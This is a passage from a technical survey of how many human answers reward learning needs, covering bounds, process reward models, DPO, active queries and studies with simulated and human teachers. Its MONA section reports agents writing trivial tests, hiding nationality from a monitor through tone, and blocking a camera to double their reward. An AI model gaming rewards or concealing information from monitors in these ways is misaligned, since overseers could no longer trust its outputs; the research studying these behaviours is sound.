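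Asking fewer questions requires more exploration, for which the bound is $\tilde O(d^2H^5|\mathcal A|B^4/\epsilon^4)$ steps. With 10 features, 20 steps per episode, four actions, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give 23 questions and 13 trillion steps. At a million steps an hour, that would take almost 1,500 years. Real tasks may need far fewer steps, but a bound on the expert's time alone doesn't show how much exploration might be needed.

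Amortila and colleagues also proved that any algorithm with a reasonable amount of exploration needs roughly $\sqrt d$ questions on the hardest tasks. These results do not settle whether the true requirement is closer to $\sqrt d$ or to $d$. If the expert's policy is linear in the features but the value function is not, the lower bound rises to about $d$.

### Mistakes made while learning

A robot that learns at work also has to limit its regret, the total return it loses over $T$ rounds compared with the best policy. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, designed an algorithm that lets the designer trade off the number of answers against regret. In every round, the agent runs its two most recent policies. The software draws random reward functions around its current estimate and asks a person to compare the two trajectories only if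 these functions disagree by more than a threshold.

If the threshold is $T^{-\beta}$, regret grows with $T^{1-\beta}$ and the number of questions with $T^{2\beta}$, for any $\beta$ up to $\tfrac12$. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with near-ties.) For 10,000 rounds, and ignoring all other factors, this gives:

| $\beta$ | Regret | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| ¼ | 1,000 | 100 |
| ½ | 100 | 10,000 |

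Cutting regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many questions. Sekhari and colleagues had already proved that no algorithm can improve on this ratio in the worst case. However, the ratio ignores large factors. The full regret bound contains a constant term that grows with $d^{8.5}$, which is over 300 million for 10 features, so the bound is not useful for a run of 10,000 rounds.

The worst case involves actions that are nearly tied. If the best action always leads by a clear margin, Sekhari and colleagues' algorithm stops querying once only one action could still be the best, and the number of questions no longer grows with $T$. The bound on that number is proportional to $d^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is now the smallest lead, and also grows with the cube of the number of actions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) removes the dependence on the number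 of actions for language models.

### Shrinking the exponential factor

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) weakens the main theoretical argument against comparing trajectories. It presents an algorithm whose bound grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. At a range of 10, the seventh power is 10 million, compared with 485 million for the squared factor in REGIME. But at a range of 4, the seventh power is about 16,000 and the squared factor about 3,200, so the new bound helps mainly when rewards vary widely.

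*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) goes further for single-step decisions. The dominant long-run term in its regret bound depends on the slope of the logistic curve when both options are the best one, where the gap is 0 and $1/\sigma'$ is only 4. As a learner improves, it increasingly compares good options with each other, and these comparisons give the most information about the size of a gap. In the long run, preferences are therefore about as efficient as seeing the rewards directly. The exponential factor remains in a term that matters less as $T$ grows, but that term may still dominate for a learner with only a few hundred answers.

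Pavlovic and colleagues replace linear features with a much broader class of smooth functions. Their algorithm, PROSTO, receives one comparison per round, and its average loss shrinks towards zero, though the guaranteed rate can be very slow. For a common choice of smoothness and a five-dimensional space of states and actions, the average loss falls with the twelfth root of the number of comparisons, so halving the loss takes 4,096 times as many comparisons. The far smaller bounds above depend on assuming linearity, which may be unrealistic.

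### From a bound to a budget

None of these formulas can tell a designer to buy 300 answers instead of 3,000. They are more useful for estimating how a budget should change when the task does:

| Change | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|
| Twice as many features | 4 times as many answers |
| Episodes twice as long, comparing actions | 8 times |
| Episodes twice as long, comparing trajectories | 32 times, and more if $r_{\max}$ rises |
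| Good-or-bad labels right 60% of the time instead of 80% | 9 times |
| Half the permitted loss, REGIME | 4 times |
| Half the permitted loss, actions without near-ties | Twice |
| Half the permitted loss, Kong and Yang's labels | No change |

The designer can estimate $1/\sigma'$, which the formulas leave out, by running a pilot that asks several people the same clear-cut questions and measures how often they agree on the better option. If they agree 90% of the time, $1/\sigma'$ is about 11, and if they agree 99.9% of the time, it is about 1,000. At 99.9% agreement, the answers give almost no information about how much better one option is, so a learner that needs the sizes of the gaps would learn more from questions about closer alternatives.

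The designer can then train the agent on 100 answers and again on 200, with several random seeds each, and measure how far its success rate falls short of the target. If the shortfall drops from 20 percentage points to 14, it matches the $1/\epsilon^2$ pattern, and reducing it to 2 percentage points would take about 10,000 answers. If it drops to 10 instead, the $1/\epsilon$ pattern fits better and about 1,000 answers should be enough. Extrapolating this far from two measurements is unreliable, so it is safer to collect the answers in batches and repeat the calculation after each one. If the success rate levels off well below the target, the likely cause is a wrong feedback model or missing features, and more answers of the same kind won't help.

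## Judging the single steps of language models

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, so it also takes one action after another. The state is the text so far, including the user's request, and each action adds to it. The designer decides whether an action is a token (a word or part of a word), a reasoning step such as one line of a calculation, or a call to a tool such as a search engine. After a token or a reasoning step, the next state is the old text plus the new piece. A tool call also adds whatever the tool returns, which the model can't fully predict.

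For mathematics problems, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, without discounting. The value of an unfinished solution is then the probability that the model will reach the correct final answer from there. A person who calls a step "good" may be judging this probability or something simpler.

### Three meanings of a good step

Suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20% discount, and the model has to work out the original price. It gets this question right 60% of the time. The table shows three possible first steps, with invented probabilities.

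| First step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change in the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coat now costs £40. | Yes | 60% | 0 |
| £40 is 80% of the original price. | Yes | 95% | +35 points |
| The discount was 20% of £40, which is £8. | No | 10% | −50 points |

The last two columns give each step's Q-value and advantage under the model's current policy. The first step only repeats the question. It is correct and leaves a fair chance of success, but it makes no progress, so its advantage is 0.

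Q-values and advantages can rank steps differently when the steps come from different unfinished solutions, as in a search that keeps only the best few. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that a search using Q-values can keep a harmful step because the step started from a promising position. For example, a step that lowers the chance of success from 70% to 65% has a higher Q-value than one that raises it from 20% to 40%, but a lower advantage.

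The choice also matters if the designer uses the labels as rewards. If every correct step earns 1, the model can collect more reward by repeating the question, which is the loop problem again. Rewarding each step with the change in the chance of success avoids this, because the changes always add up to the final result minus the starting chance. A correct solution to the coat problem earns $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ in total, however many empty steps it contains.

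Instructions to annotators sometimes combine the correctness of a step with its value. In *AutoPRM* (2024), people looked for the first step that was either incorrect or made the correct solution unreachable without revising that step. The second condition is about value. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) instead trains one model on separate labels for correctness and value.

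### OpenAI's human labels

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step of a model's mathematical solutions as positive, negative or neutral. A positive step had to be correct and reasonable. People used neutral for ambiguous cases, such as a valid step that was a poor suggestion. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. If each label took ten seconds, the labelling would take about 2,200 hours.

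The researchers used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the probability that each step is correct. They scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. For comparison, they trained an outcome reward model only on whether the final answer was right. They then used each model to pick the best of many solutions to the same problem. The process reward model's choices were correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, its choices were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

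The two models were trained on different sets of solutions, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used their large process reward model, in place of human labellers, to supply labels for smaller reward models, all trained on the same solutions. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every dataset size.

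Lightman and colleagues used the same simulated teacher to measure how much it helps to choose which solutions to label. A small model first scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the ones this model had rated highest among those with a wrong final answer, so it must have misjudged at least one step in each. The researchers estimate that labelling randomly chosen solutions would take 2.6 times as many labels to achieve the same performance.

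This estimate compares the slopes of two fitted lines, and the largest selected dataset did slightly worse than its line predicted. Retraining the selecting model along the way was unstable and brought no further gain. Real annotators might also need longer to find an error in a convincing solution. Still, because the final answers are already known, the rule can find mistakes that the model is confident about, which rules based on uncertainty miss.

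### Rollouts instead of people

If the final answers are known, software can also label the steps. *Athena* (2025) describes the standard method, which comes from a system called Math-Shepherd. A model completes the solution several times from the step in question, and the label is the share of these completions, or rollouts, that reach the right answer. This share estimates the step's Q-value under that model. A simpler version labels the step correct if any rollout succeeds.

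Using such labels to judge correctness causes errors in both directions. Suppose each label is based on eight rollouts. If a step is correct but the model succeeds from it only 20% of the time, there is a 17% chance that all eight rollouts fail and the step is labelled bad. If a step is wrong but the model recovers 5% of the time, there is a 34% chance that at least one rollout succeeds and the step is labelled good. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes a correction for steps that look too good because the model later fixes its mistakes. *Athena* keeps only the labels on which a weak and a strong model agree.

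*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from rollouts, from humans and from another language model acting as a judge. One test measured how well the resulting process reward models chose the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems. The other measured how well they found the first wrong step in a solution, or recognised that there was none. Its score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors.

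| Source of labels | Training samples | Right answer chosen from eight | Score for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| AI judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Training on human labels gave much better results for finding errors, with less than a third of the data. It gave slightly worse results for choosing answers, although none of the three reward models beat picking the most common answer, which was right 66.2% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to language models often reaching the right answer through faulty steps. A reward model that accepts such a solution gets credit for choosing a right answer, while one that detects the fault may reject it.

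The meaning of the labels also affects how to score a whole solution. Multiplying the step scores makes sense if they are probabilities that each step is correct. But if they are chances of success, the product penalizes a solution for early uncertainty that later steps resolved. For example, a perfect solution to the coat problem with chances of success of 60%, 95% and 100% after its three steps would score only 0.57. For models trained on rollouts, Zhang and colleagues got better results by using only the last step's score.

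They then combined the two automatic methods, rollouts and the AI judge, keeping only the solutions where both placed the first error at the same step. This removed about 60% of the data. A model trained on labels filtered this way scored 73.5 for finding errors, compared with 56.5 for the model of the same size trained on human labels, the best single source.

### Measuring progress with a different model

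Setlur and colleagues use rollouts to measure progress instead of correctness. Earlier process reward models with automatic labels had improved on outcome models by only 1–2% in reinforcement learning. The researchers' explanation for this small gain depends on which model does the rollouts.

If the model being trained also does the rollouts, the advantages estimated from them add nothing, because an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm already calculates them from the final result. Rollouts from a much stronger model don't help either, since it can solve the problem after almost any step, good or bad. Nor do rollouts from a very weak model, which fails after almost every step.

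One way to get a suitable model is to give the original model several attempts. If it succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose a step raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.3. With four attempts, the chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.76, so the progress is easier to see. With 100 attempts, the chance is practically 1 both before and after the step. In experiments, moderate values of $K$ worked best.

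The method adds this measure of progress to the reward for the final answer and uses no human labels for the steps. With Google's Gemma 2 models, reinforcement learning needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples as with an outcome reward model, and accuracy was more than 6% higher.

### Where human labels still matter

In mathematics, formal checkers can now do some of the labelling that people did for PRM800K. *LeanPRM* (2026) pairs every step of a written proof with a formal step that the proof checker Lean can verify. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs without human annotation. A verifier trained on these labels did better than one trained in the same way on PRM800K. Part of the advantage may come from PRM800K covering short solutions to problems instead of proofs.

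Rollouts need known final answers but no formal checker. The method in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) needs neither, because it trains on the probabilities that a language model assigns when it judges the steps. The learner then depends entirely on that model's judgement, so someone has to check how good that judgement is.

Judging single steps is harder for agents that use tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action is correct, and developers have to estimate this from the outcome. *PRO-Step* (2026) used an AI labeller to judge the steps of a model that answers questions by searching for information. The researchers labelled 50 runs and agreed with 84% of the AI's labels. They also had a more advanced model check the labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two models scored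 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps.

The criterion for a reasoning step was whether it provided new and useful information, which is close to asking whether it made progress. Human judgement seems most needed for this question, because automatic labels are least trustworthy here. But *PRO-Step* acknowledges that people may also disagree about what is useful, so a designer would need several people to label the same steps. For correctness in mathematics, it probably makes more sense for people to check a sample of automatic labels than to label every step.

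### A language model as a Q-function

Judgements of whole responses can also provide scores for their parts. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shows that this happens in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons between responses.

For each possible next token, a language model calculates a number called a logit, $\ell(s,a)$, and turns these numbers into probabilities:

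$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell(s,a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\ell(s,a')/\beta}}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls how random the choice is. In reinforcement learning that also rewards randomness, the optimal policy has this form, with $Q^*(s,a)$ in place of $\ell(s,a)$. The logits of any language model are therefore the optimal Q-values for some reward function, even if the model writes nonsense. Training on preferences must find logits whose reward function agrees with people's choices.

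DPO also penalises departures from a reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before this training. With that penalty, the Bellman equation gives the reward for a token:

$$r(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) - V^*(s')$$

When we add up the rewards over a response, the values of the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = V^*(s_0) + \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

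Two responses to the same prompt share the starting value $V^*(s_0)$, so it cancels when they are compared. This leaves the DPO loss, which already contains a score for every token. The score equals $r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which is an optimal advantage. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token whose probability falls from 20% to 2% during training gets a score of $0.1 \times \ln(0.02/0.20) \approx -0.23$.

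The derivation has four conditions:

- Each action must have a certain outcome. This holds for adding a token but not for a tool call with an unpredictable result, because the values would no longer cancel exactly.
- People must compare the total rewards of the two responses, with errors that follow the logistic model.
- Both responses must start from the same prompt.
- Both must be complete, so that no value remains after the last token.

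Even then, comparisons determine the advantages but not the full Q-values, as they do for single actions. The accuracy of the learned advantages also depends on the training data.

There is limited evidence that DPO assigns blame to the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry-level to management. The trained model gave low scores to the altered words and hardly changed its scores for the others. This suggests that the model had learned which parts of a response matter, but the example is only an illustration.

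In a larger test, they searched for responses with a high total probability instead of generating one token at a time. Keeping five candidates throughout the search raised the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summary by 10–15%. With more candidates, the summaries became much longer and the results got worse, probably because the search began to select responses whose learned scores were too high.

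### Asking only about uncertain pairs

DPO normally uses a preference label for every pair of responses in the dataset. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, by Ji, He and Gu, presents two methods that use fewer labels. Both methods treat a whole response as a single action.

APPO, the theoretical method, assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It asks about two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$ only if

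$$\|\phi(x,y_1) - \phi(x,y_2)\|_{\Sigma^{-1}} > \Gamma,$$

which means that earlier questions say little about the difference between them. This is the measure that REGIME uses to choose pairs of policies. If the difference is below the threshold $\Gamma$, APPO neither asks nor changes its policy. Its query bound, mentioned earlier, is $\tilde O(d^2/\Delta^2)$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between a best response and a worse one. However, setting $\Gamma$ correctly requires knowing $\Delta$. With 1,000 features and a gap of 0.05, the formula gives 400 million questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

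ADPO is the practical method. It uses the implicit DPO reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$, and asks for a label if

$$|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)| \leq c.$$

At $c = 1.3$, ADPO queries a preference label whenever the model gives its preferred response less than about a 79% chance of being better. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label.

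Ji, He and Gu tested ADPO on two language models with 7 billion parameters. The fixed tests in the table cover common sense and truthfulness. MT-Bench contains open-ended questions, and GPT-4 grades the answers.

| Model | Method | Labels used | Average on three fixed tests | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-Beta | DPO | 62,000 | 62.8 | 7.41 |
| | ADPO | 16,000 | 65.9 | 7.20 |
| Zephyr-Gemma | DPO | 6,751 | 64.7 | 5.72 |
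| | ADPO | 3,652 | 67.2 | 6.51 |

ADPO used about a quarter of the labels for one model and half for the other. Most of its lead on the fixed tests came from one test, TruthfulQA. It did slightly worse than DPO on MT-Bench with the first model and better with the second.

The pseudo-labels were essential. Without them, the method used 34,000 labels on Zephyr-Beta and scored 62.9, almost the same as DPO. About 76% of the pseudo-labels agreed with the dataset, so nearly a quarter of them trained the model on the opposite preference. ADPO never collects human labels for these confident mistakes. Lightman and colleagues could look for such mistakes because they had final answers to check against, but most chatbot requests have no final answer to check.

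The researchers used datasets that already contained all the labels, so nobody had to wait for the model to choose its next question. They note that such waiting may make the method slower for human annotators than labelling a large dataset all at once. The query bound applies only to APPO, and they leave a theory of ADPO to future work.

### Approval without waiting for the outcome

Rollouts judge a step by what happens afterwards. MONA, the Google DeepMind method from the first section, deliberately prevents this. The agent chooses

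$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\big],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues define approval as an estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. It is therefore a judgement of progress. As with TAMER, $\gamma$ is 0, so the agent has no incentive to use one step to set up a higher reward in a later one.

In the earlier test-writing experiment, this kept a model from writing trivial tests for its own code. A second experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised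 any mention of nationality.

The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached a score that should have been impossible without knowing the applicant's nationality, yet it hardly ever triggered the monitor. It had learned to hide the nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant, whose loan it should accept, more favourably than an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as high as a model can without using nationality, and the same change didn't affect its score.

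The researchers then replaced the overseer's judgement with a rollout, in which a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The quality of that decision became the approval for the rewriting step. The hidden signals returned, because the frozen copy also responded to the tone. Even with $\gamma = 0$, the agent can learn a scheme that its overseer doesn't understand if the approval depends on the scheme's success. Automatic step labels based on rollouts are therefore unsuitable for MONA.

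In the third experiment, an agent on a grid gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and the task ends when a camera detects this. If the agent blocks the camera with one of the two boxes, it can push both into the hole and double its reward. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended and got half the reward. Its approval came from the value function of a policy that did the task properly.

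Farquhar and colleagues then added noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the agent needed to plan more steps ahead to solve the task at all. At some planning horizon the agent still did well without blocking the camera, but a designer would have to find that horizon, and if it was too long, the agent blocked the camera again. An overseer with no foresight would be worse, and in the corridor would approve equally of both moves from B.

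The overseer also has to decide who to assume will finish the task. The safest option is to approve only steps that would help if the overseer finished it, but this limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. Farquhar and colleagues expect it will often be better to predict how useful a step would be if the agent finished the task. People can usually evaluate a plan more easily than produce one, so this allows the agent to do better than its overseer.

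MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. An agent still has an incentive to make a bad step look good to its overseer. The researchers recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. In early 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought closer monitoring was enough and the loss of performance was not worth it.

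None of the three experiments used human approval. Language models judged the test cases and monitored the loan applications, and a program calculated the approval in the camera task. It is still unknown whether people can foresee how useful a step will be well enough to train a capable agent this way.

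## Testing with simulated teachers and real people

The MONA experiments used no human answers, and most reported savings in queries also come from simulated teachers. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) surveyed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on anyone but the authors. Only 41% of those, or about nine studies at most, included non-experts.

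Researchers use simulated teachers for practical reasons. Comparing six algorithms on ten tasks, with five runs each and 500 answers per run, requires 150,000 answers. At seven seconds each, a person would need about 292 hours. A program needs almost no time, and because it answers using the true reward, researchers can also use that reward to score the trained agent exactly.

### What a simulated teacher leaves out

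The usual simulated teacher adds up the true reward in each of two clips and prefers the clip with the higher total. This partial-return model ignores the state in which each clip ends, and in the delivery game it fit people's preferences less well than the regret model did.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) uses a different simulated teacher for comparisons of single actions, one that calculates the optimal advantages from a hidden reward and draws its answers from the logistic model. This teacher accounts for later rewards, but someone has to solve the task before it can answer any questions. With either kind of teacher, if the learner assumes the same formula that the teacher uses, the experiment can't show whether people follow that formula.

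A simulated teacher answers immediately, doesn't tire and usually keeps the same standards throughout. Metz and colleagues treat a person's knowledge and exhaustion as part of the state in which that person gives feedback. In most simulated teachers this part of the state never changes, so testing with them favours methods that need immediate answers or reuse very old ones.

### The imperfect teachers of B-Pref

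Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around teachers with human-like faults. Their basic formula is

$$P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{c_1} \gamma^{H-t} r_t - \sum_{c_2} \gamma^{H-t} r_t\Big]\Big),$$

where $H$ is the length of a clip and $\beta$ sets how consistent the teacher is. Here $\gamma$ reduces the weight of earlier steps, to imitate someone who mostly remembers how a clip ended.

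| Teacher | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Random | Uses $\beta = 1$, so it picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by 1 and 99% when they differ by 5 |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough |
| Undecided | Calls a tie if the totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Uses $\gamma = 0.9$, so the last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight |

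For the skipping and undecided teachers, "enough" and "close" mean a tenth of what the agent currently earns on average over a clip of that length, so the skipping teacher becomes stricter as the agent improves.

Lee and colleagues tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, on two walking tasks and two manipulation tasks. Both did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and undecided teachers, but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On the harder walking task, with a four-legged robot, skipped questions and ties led to better results than perfect answers. Wrong answers did much more harm than missing ones. A standard remedy, training towards 95% confidence in each answer instead of 100%, hardly helped.

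Later work suggests that an error rate of 10% was not too pessimistic. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) varied the rate from 0 to 20% and found that some existing methods lost up to 73% of their performance on some datasets. It gives around 25% as a realistic rate of disagreement between human labellers, which is about how often two people would disagree if each independently got 15% of the answers wrong.

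### The same methods with people

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) compared human and simulated answers on Atari games. Agents trained on 5,500 answers from hired raters mostly did as well as, or slightly worse than, agents trained on the same number of simulated answers. Often they did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer simulated answers. Possible reasons include labelling errors, inconsistency between raters, and an uneven pace of work that bunched the answers together. In Qbert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips confused the raters.

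More recent tests have found smaller gaps between results with human and simulated teachers. Muslimani and Taylor's method, SDP, gives the lowest possible reward to 50,000 steps of random behaviour, so the reward model already scores bad behaviour low before anyone answers a question. They tested it with 16 people on two simple balancing tasks, with 40 or 48 comparisons per run. On both tasks it beat PEBBLE in either learning speed or final performance, and on one its results were similar with human and simulated teachers. They chose these tasks because a few answers were enough to solve them.

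*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) asked eight people for 100 ratings per task on simulated robots. Participants chose their own number of rating levels, which ranged from 4 to 12. Unlike the simulated raters, they often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned nearly the same environment reward. Agents trained on human ratings still did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ones.

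For simple movement tasks that need about 100 answers or fewer, a simulated teacher seems to be a reasonable guide. These studies can't show whether this is still true after thousands of answers. A simulated teacher is more convincing if researchers have checked that it ranks algorithms the same way people do, as the Q-OIL study did for interventions.

### Questions that people can tell apart

B-Pref's mistaken teacher errs as often on obvious questions as on close ones. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, measured how people actually answer. Five people each compared 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot, with a reference video of the desired posture above them. They could choose left, right or "can't decide". The researchers defined how easy a pair should be to judge as

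$$d_{\text{disc}} = \big|d(\tau_1) - d(\tau_2)\big|,$$

where $d(\tau)$ is the distance between a robot's posture and the target, on a normalised scale. Suppose one robot stands 8 cm too high and the other 8 cm too low. They look quite different, but they are equally far from the target, so $d_{\text{disc}}$ is 0 and nobody can say which is better.

For the pairs with the smallest differences, people chose "can't decide" about 60% of the time. When the difference was above 0.4, they always chose a side. When people chose a side, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level, and always right when the difference was above 0.3. *CLARIFY* (2025) reports the same pattern for clips with varying differences in return. People therefore resemble a mixture of the undecided and random simulated teachers more than the mistaken one.

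To choose questions, DAPPER trains a second network on the "can't decide" answers to predict which pairs people can judge. After every ten questions, it trains a new policy from scratch and rewards it partly for behaviour that people could tell apart from that of earlier policies. The researchers measured how many fewer queries this required, using a simulated annotator that gave no preference below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, values they took from the five people's answers. At 0.4, DAPPER needed less than a third as many queries as a version without the reward for distinguishable behaviour. A standard method that compared clips from a single policy failed to reach the target within 2,000 queries.

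Easy questions are not always useful, however. On B-Pref's four-legged robot, choosing the pairs the learner was most uncertain about worked better than choosing at random, even though the undecided teacher called more of them ties. A good question has an answer that the person can give but the learner can't yet predict. *SPEAR* (2026) looks for such questions by weighting the expected information from each pair by the predicted chance of getting an answer. The answers come from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text and may abstain. In CLARIFY's test with people, who gave 100 answers per run, they found its questions clearer and answered them more accurately than those chosen by the comparison method.

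In *Comparing Comparisons*, Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let the person choose the easier question. The software shows two pairs of clips, and the person says which pair's clips are easier to tell apart, then which of those two clips is better. The first answer gives direct information about the size of the gap between the clips in each pair, but the person may have to watch four clips instead of two.

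### Queries, minutes and attention

Two studies with the same number of queries can require different amounts of work. Kharyal and colleagues point out that a comparison requires watching two clips and a rating only one, so a person giving comparisons would have to watch twice as many clips to answer as many queries.

Hard questions also produce fewer usable answers. In Kadokawa and colleagues' study, an answer took about 7 seconds on average. If people can't decide on 60% of the closest pairs, each preference on such a pair takes $7/0.4 = 17.5$ seconds, more than twice as long as a clear answer. This assumes that people judge close pairs as quickly as clear ones, but close pairs probably take longer. DAPPER also learns from the "can't decide" answers, so they are not entirely wasted.

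The time per query depends even more on the task. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) study assistive robots such as exoskeletons, whose users have to try each new setting before comparing it with the previous one. They simulated 30 users and counted the answers needed before the learner predicted 90% of new preferences correctly. "Information" queries are expected to reveal the most about the user's reward function. "Boundary" queries are expected to do the most to settle comparisons still in doubt, allowing for error in the robot's predictions of how a setting will affect the user.

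| Choice of queries | Answers needed | Hours at 2 minutes each | Hours at 7 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 | 1.9 |
| Information | 563 | 18.8 | 1.1 |
| Boundary | 413 | 13.8 | 0.8 |

Park and Collins assume each query takes two minutes, so boundary queries save 18.2 hours by requiring 545 fewer answers. If each answer took 7 seconds, as with the robot videos, the saving would be about an hour, and a simpler method might be better.

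The number of answers needed also depends on the test set. These figures come from one with equal shares of close and clear preferences. On a set without the closest pairs, boundary queries reached the same accuracy after about 50 answers. Changing the test set therefore cut the number of answers needed by a factor of eight, compared with 2.3 for switching from random to boundary queries. Nobody has yet tried the method with real users, who would probably need many sessions to complete 14 hours of trials.

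People may also have to wait while the agent learns. Each trial in Muslimani and Taylor's study took 1 to 1.5 hours. That is at least 38 seconds per answer, even if the time covered both of the methods each person trained. People probably spent much of this time on waiting and instructions. With DAPPER, a real person would answer questions for about 70 seconds and then also have to wait for a new policy to train.

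A fairer experiment gives every method the same amount of time. *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, from the Finnish research centre FCAI, describes one such test of an interactive display that let people compare whole groups of behaviours. In the same time, people gave more informative feedback with the display than with side-by-side comparisons, and the simulated skeletons they trained performed up to 60% better. The study had few participants.

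People's attention is a third limit, because even a short question can be tiring. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had 12 people answer ten comparisons per task about a robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. In some conditions, the robot first named the feature it was unsure about, such as the distance to the laptop. This produced a better reward function from the same number of queries, and people found the questions easier and reported a lower workload. But the software was given in advance the feature that earlier teaching had neglected. In practice, it would have to detect that feature and would sometimes be wrong.

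Merker and colleagues also compared the workload of answering questions with that of guiding a robot arm by hand, which a separate group had done. Answering questions was much less physically demanding, with a score of 3.8 compared with 31.7. Overall workload was 17.4 compared with 24.2, but the difference was not significant. Without the physical part, the gap narrowed to 20.1 compared with 22.7, so questions may save less mental effort than their simplicity suggests.

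### A checklist for claims of query efficiency

1. **Who answered?** A study may include people without using them to measure the savings. Kadokawa and colleagues' five participants set the thresholds for a simulated annotator, and that annotator answered the queries behind the headline result. If real people answered, check whether any were non-experts and how long they spent.

2. **Did the simulated teacher need the environment's reward?** It usually does, and this is acceptable in a test of how many answers a method needs. It is not enough to show that answers can replace a reward or practice in the environment. The teacher for CQ2L, for example, had itself learned by practising there.

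3. **Did random queries get the same budget?** Selection rules can do worse than chance. In Park and Collins's simulations, information queries needed more answers than random ones when users cared about the largest number of outcomes tested. The budget should count the same thing for every method, preferably minutes.

4. **Which reward scored the agent?** It should be one the learner never saw, because an agent can score well on its own learned reward and still behave badly. Predicting preferences accurately is not enough either. When the robot could use any setting, boundary and information queries led to about equally good final choices after 1,000 answers, even though boundary queries had reached the accuracy target sooner. If people answered, the environment's reward may not match what they wanted. Researchers can tell people the goal in advance, as Merker and colleagues did, or ask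 a new group to judge the final behaviour.

5. **How much did results vary between people?** Five runs with one simulated teacher show how much luck in training matters, but not how much people differ. Look for individual results as well as the average, and for separate estimates of each person's reliability if several people trained the same agent. Small studies can easily miss failures. If a method fails for one person in ten, a study with eight participants has a 43% chance of including none of them.
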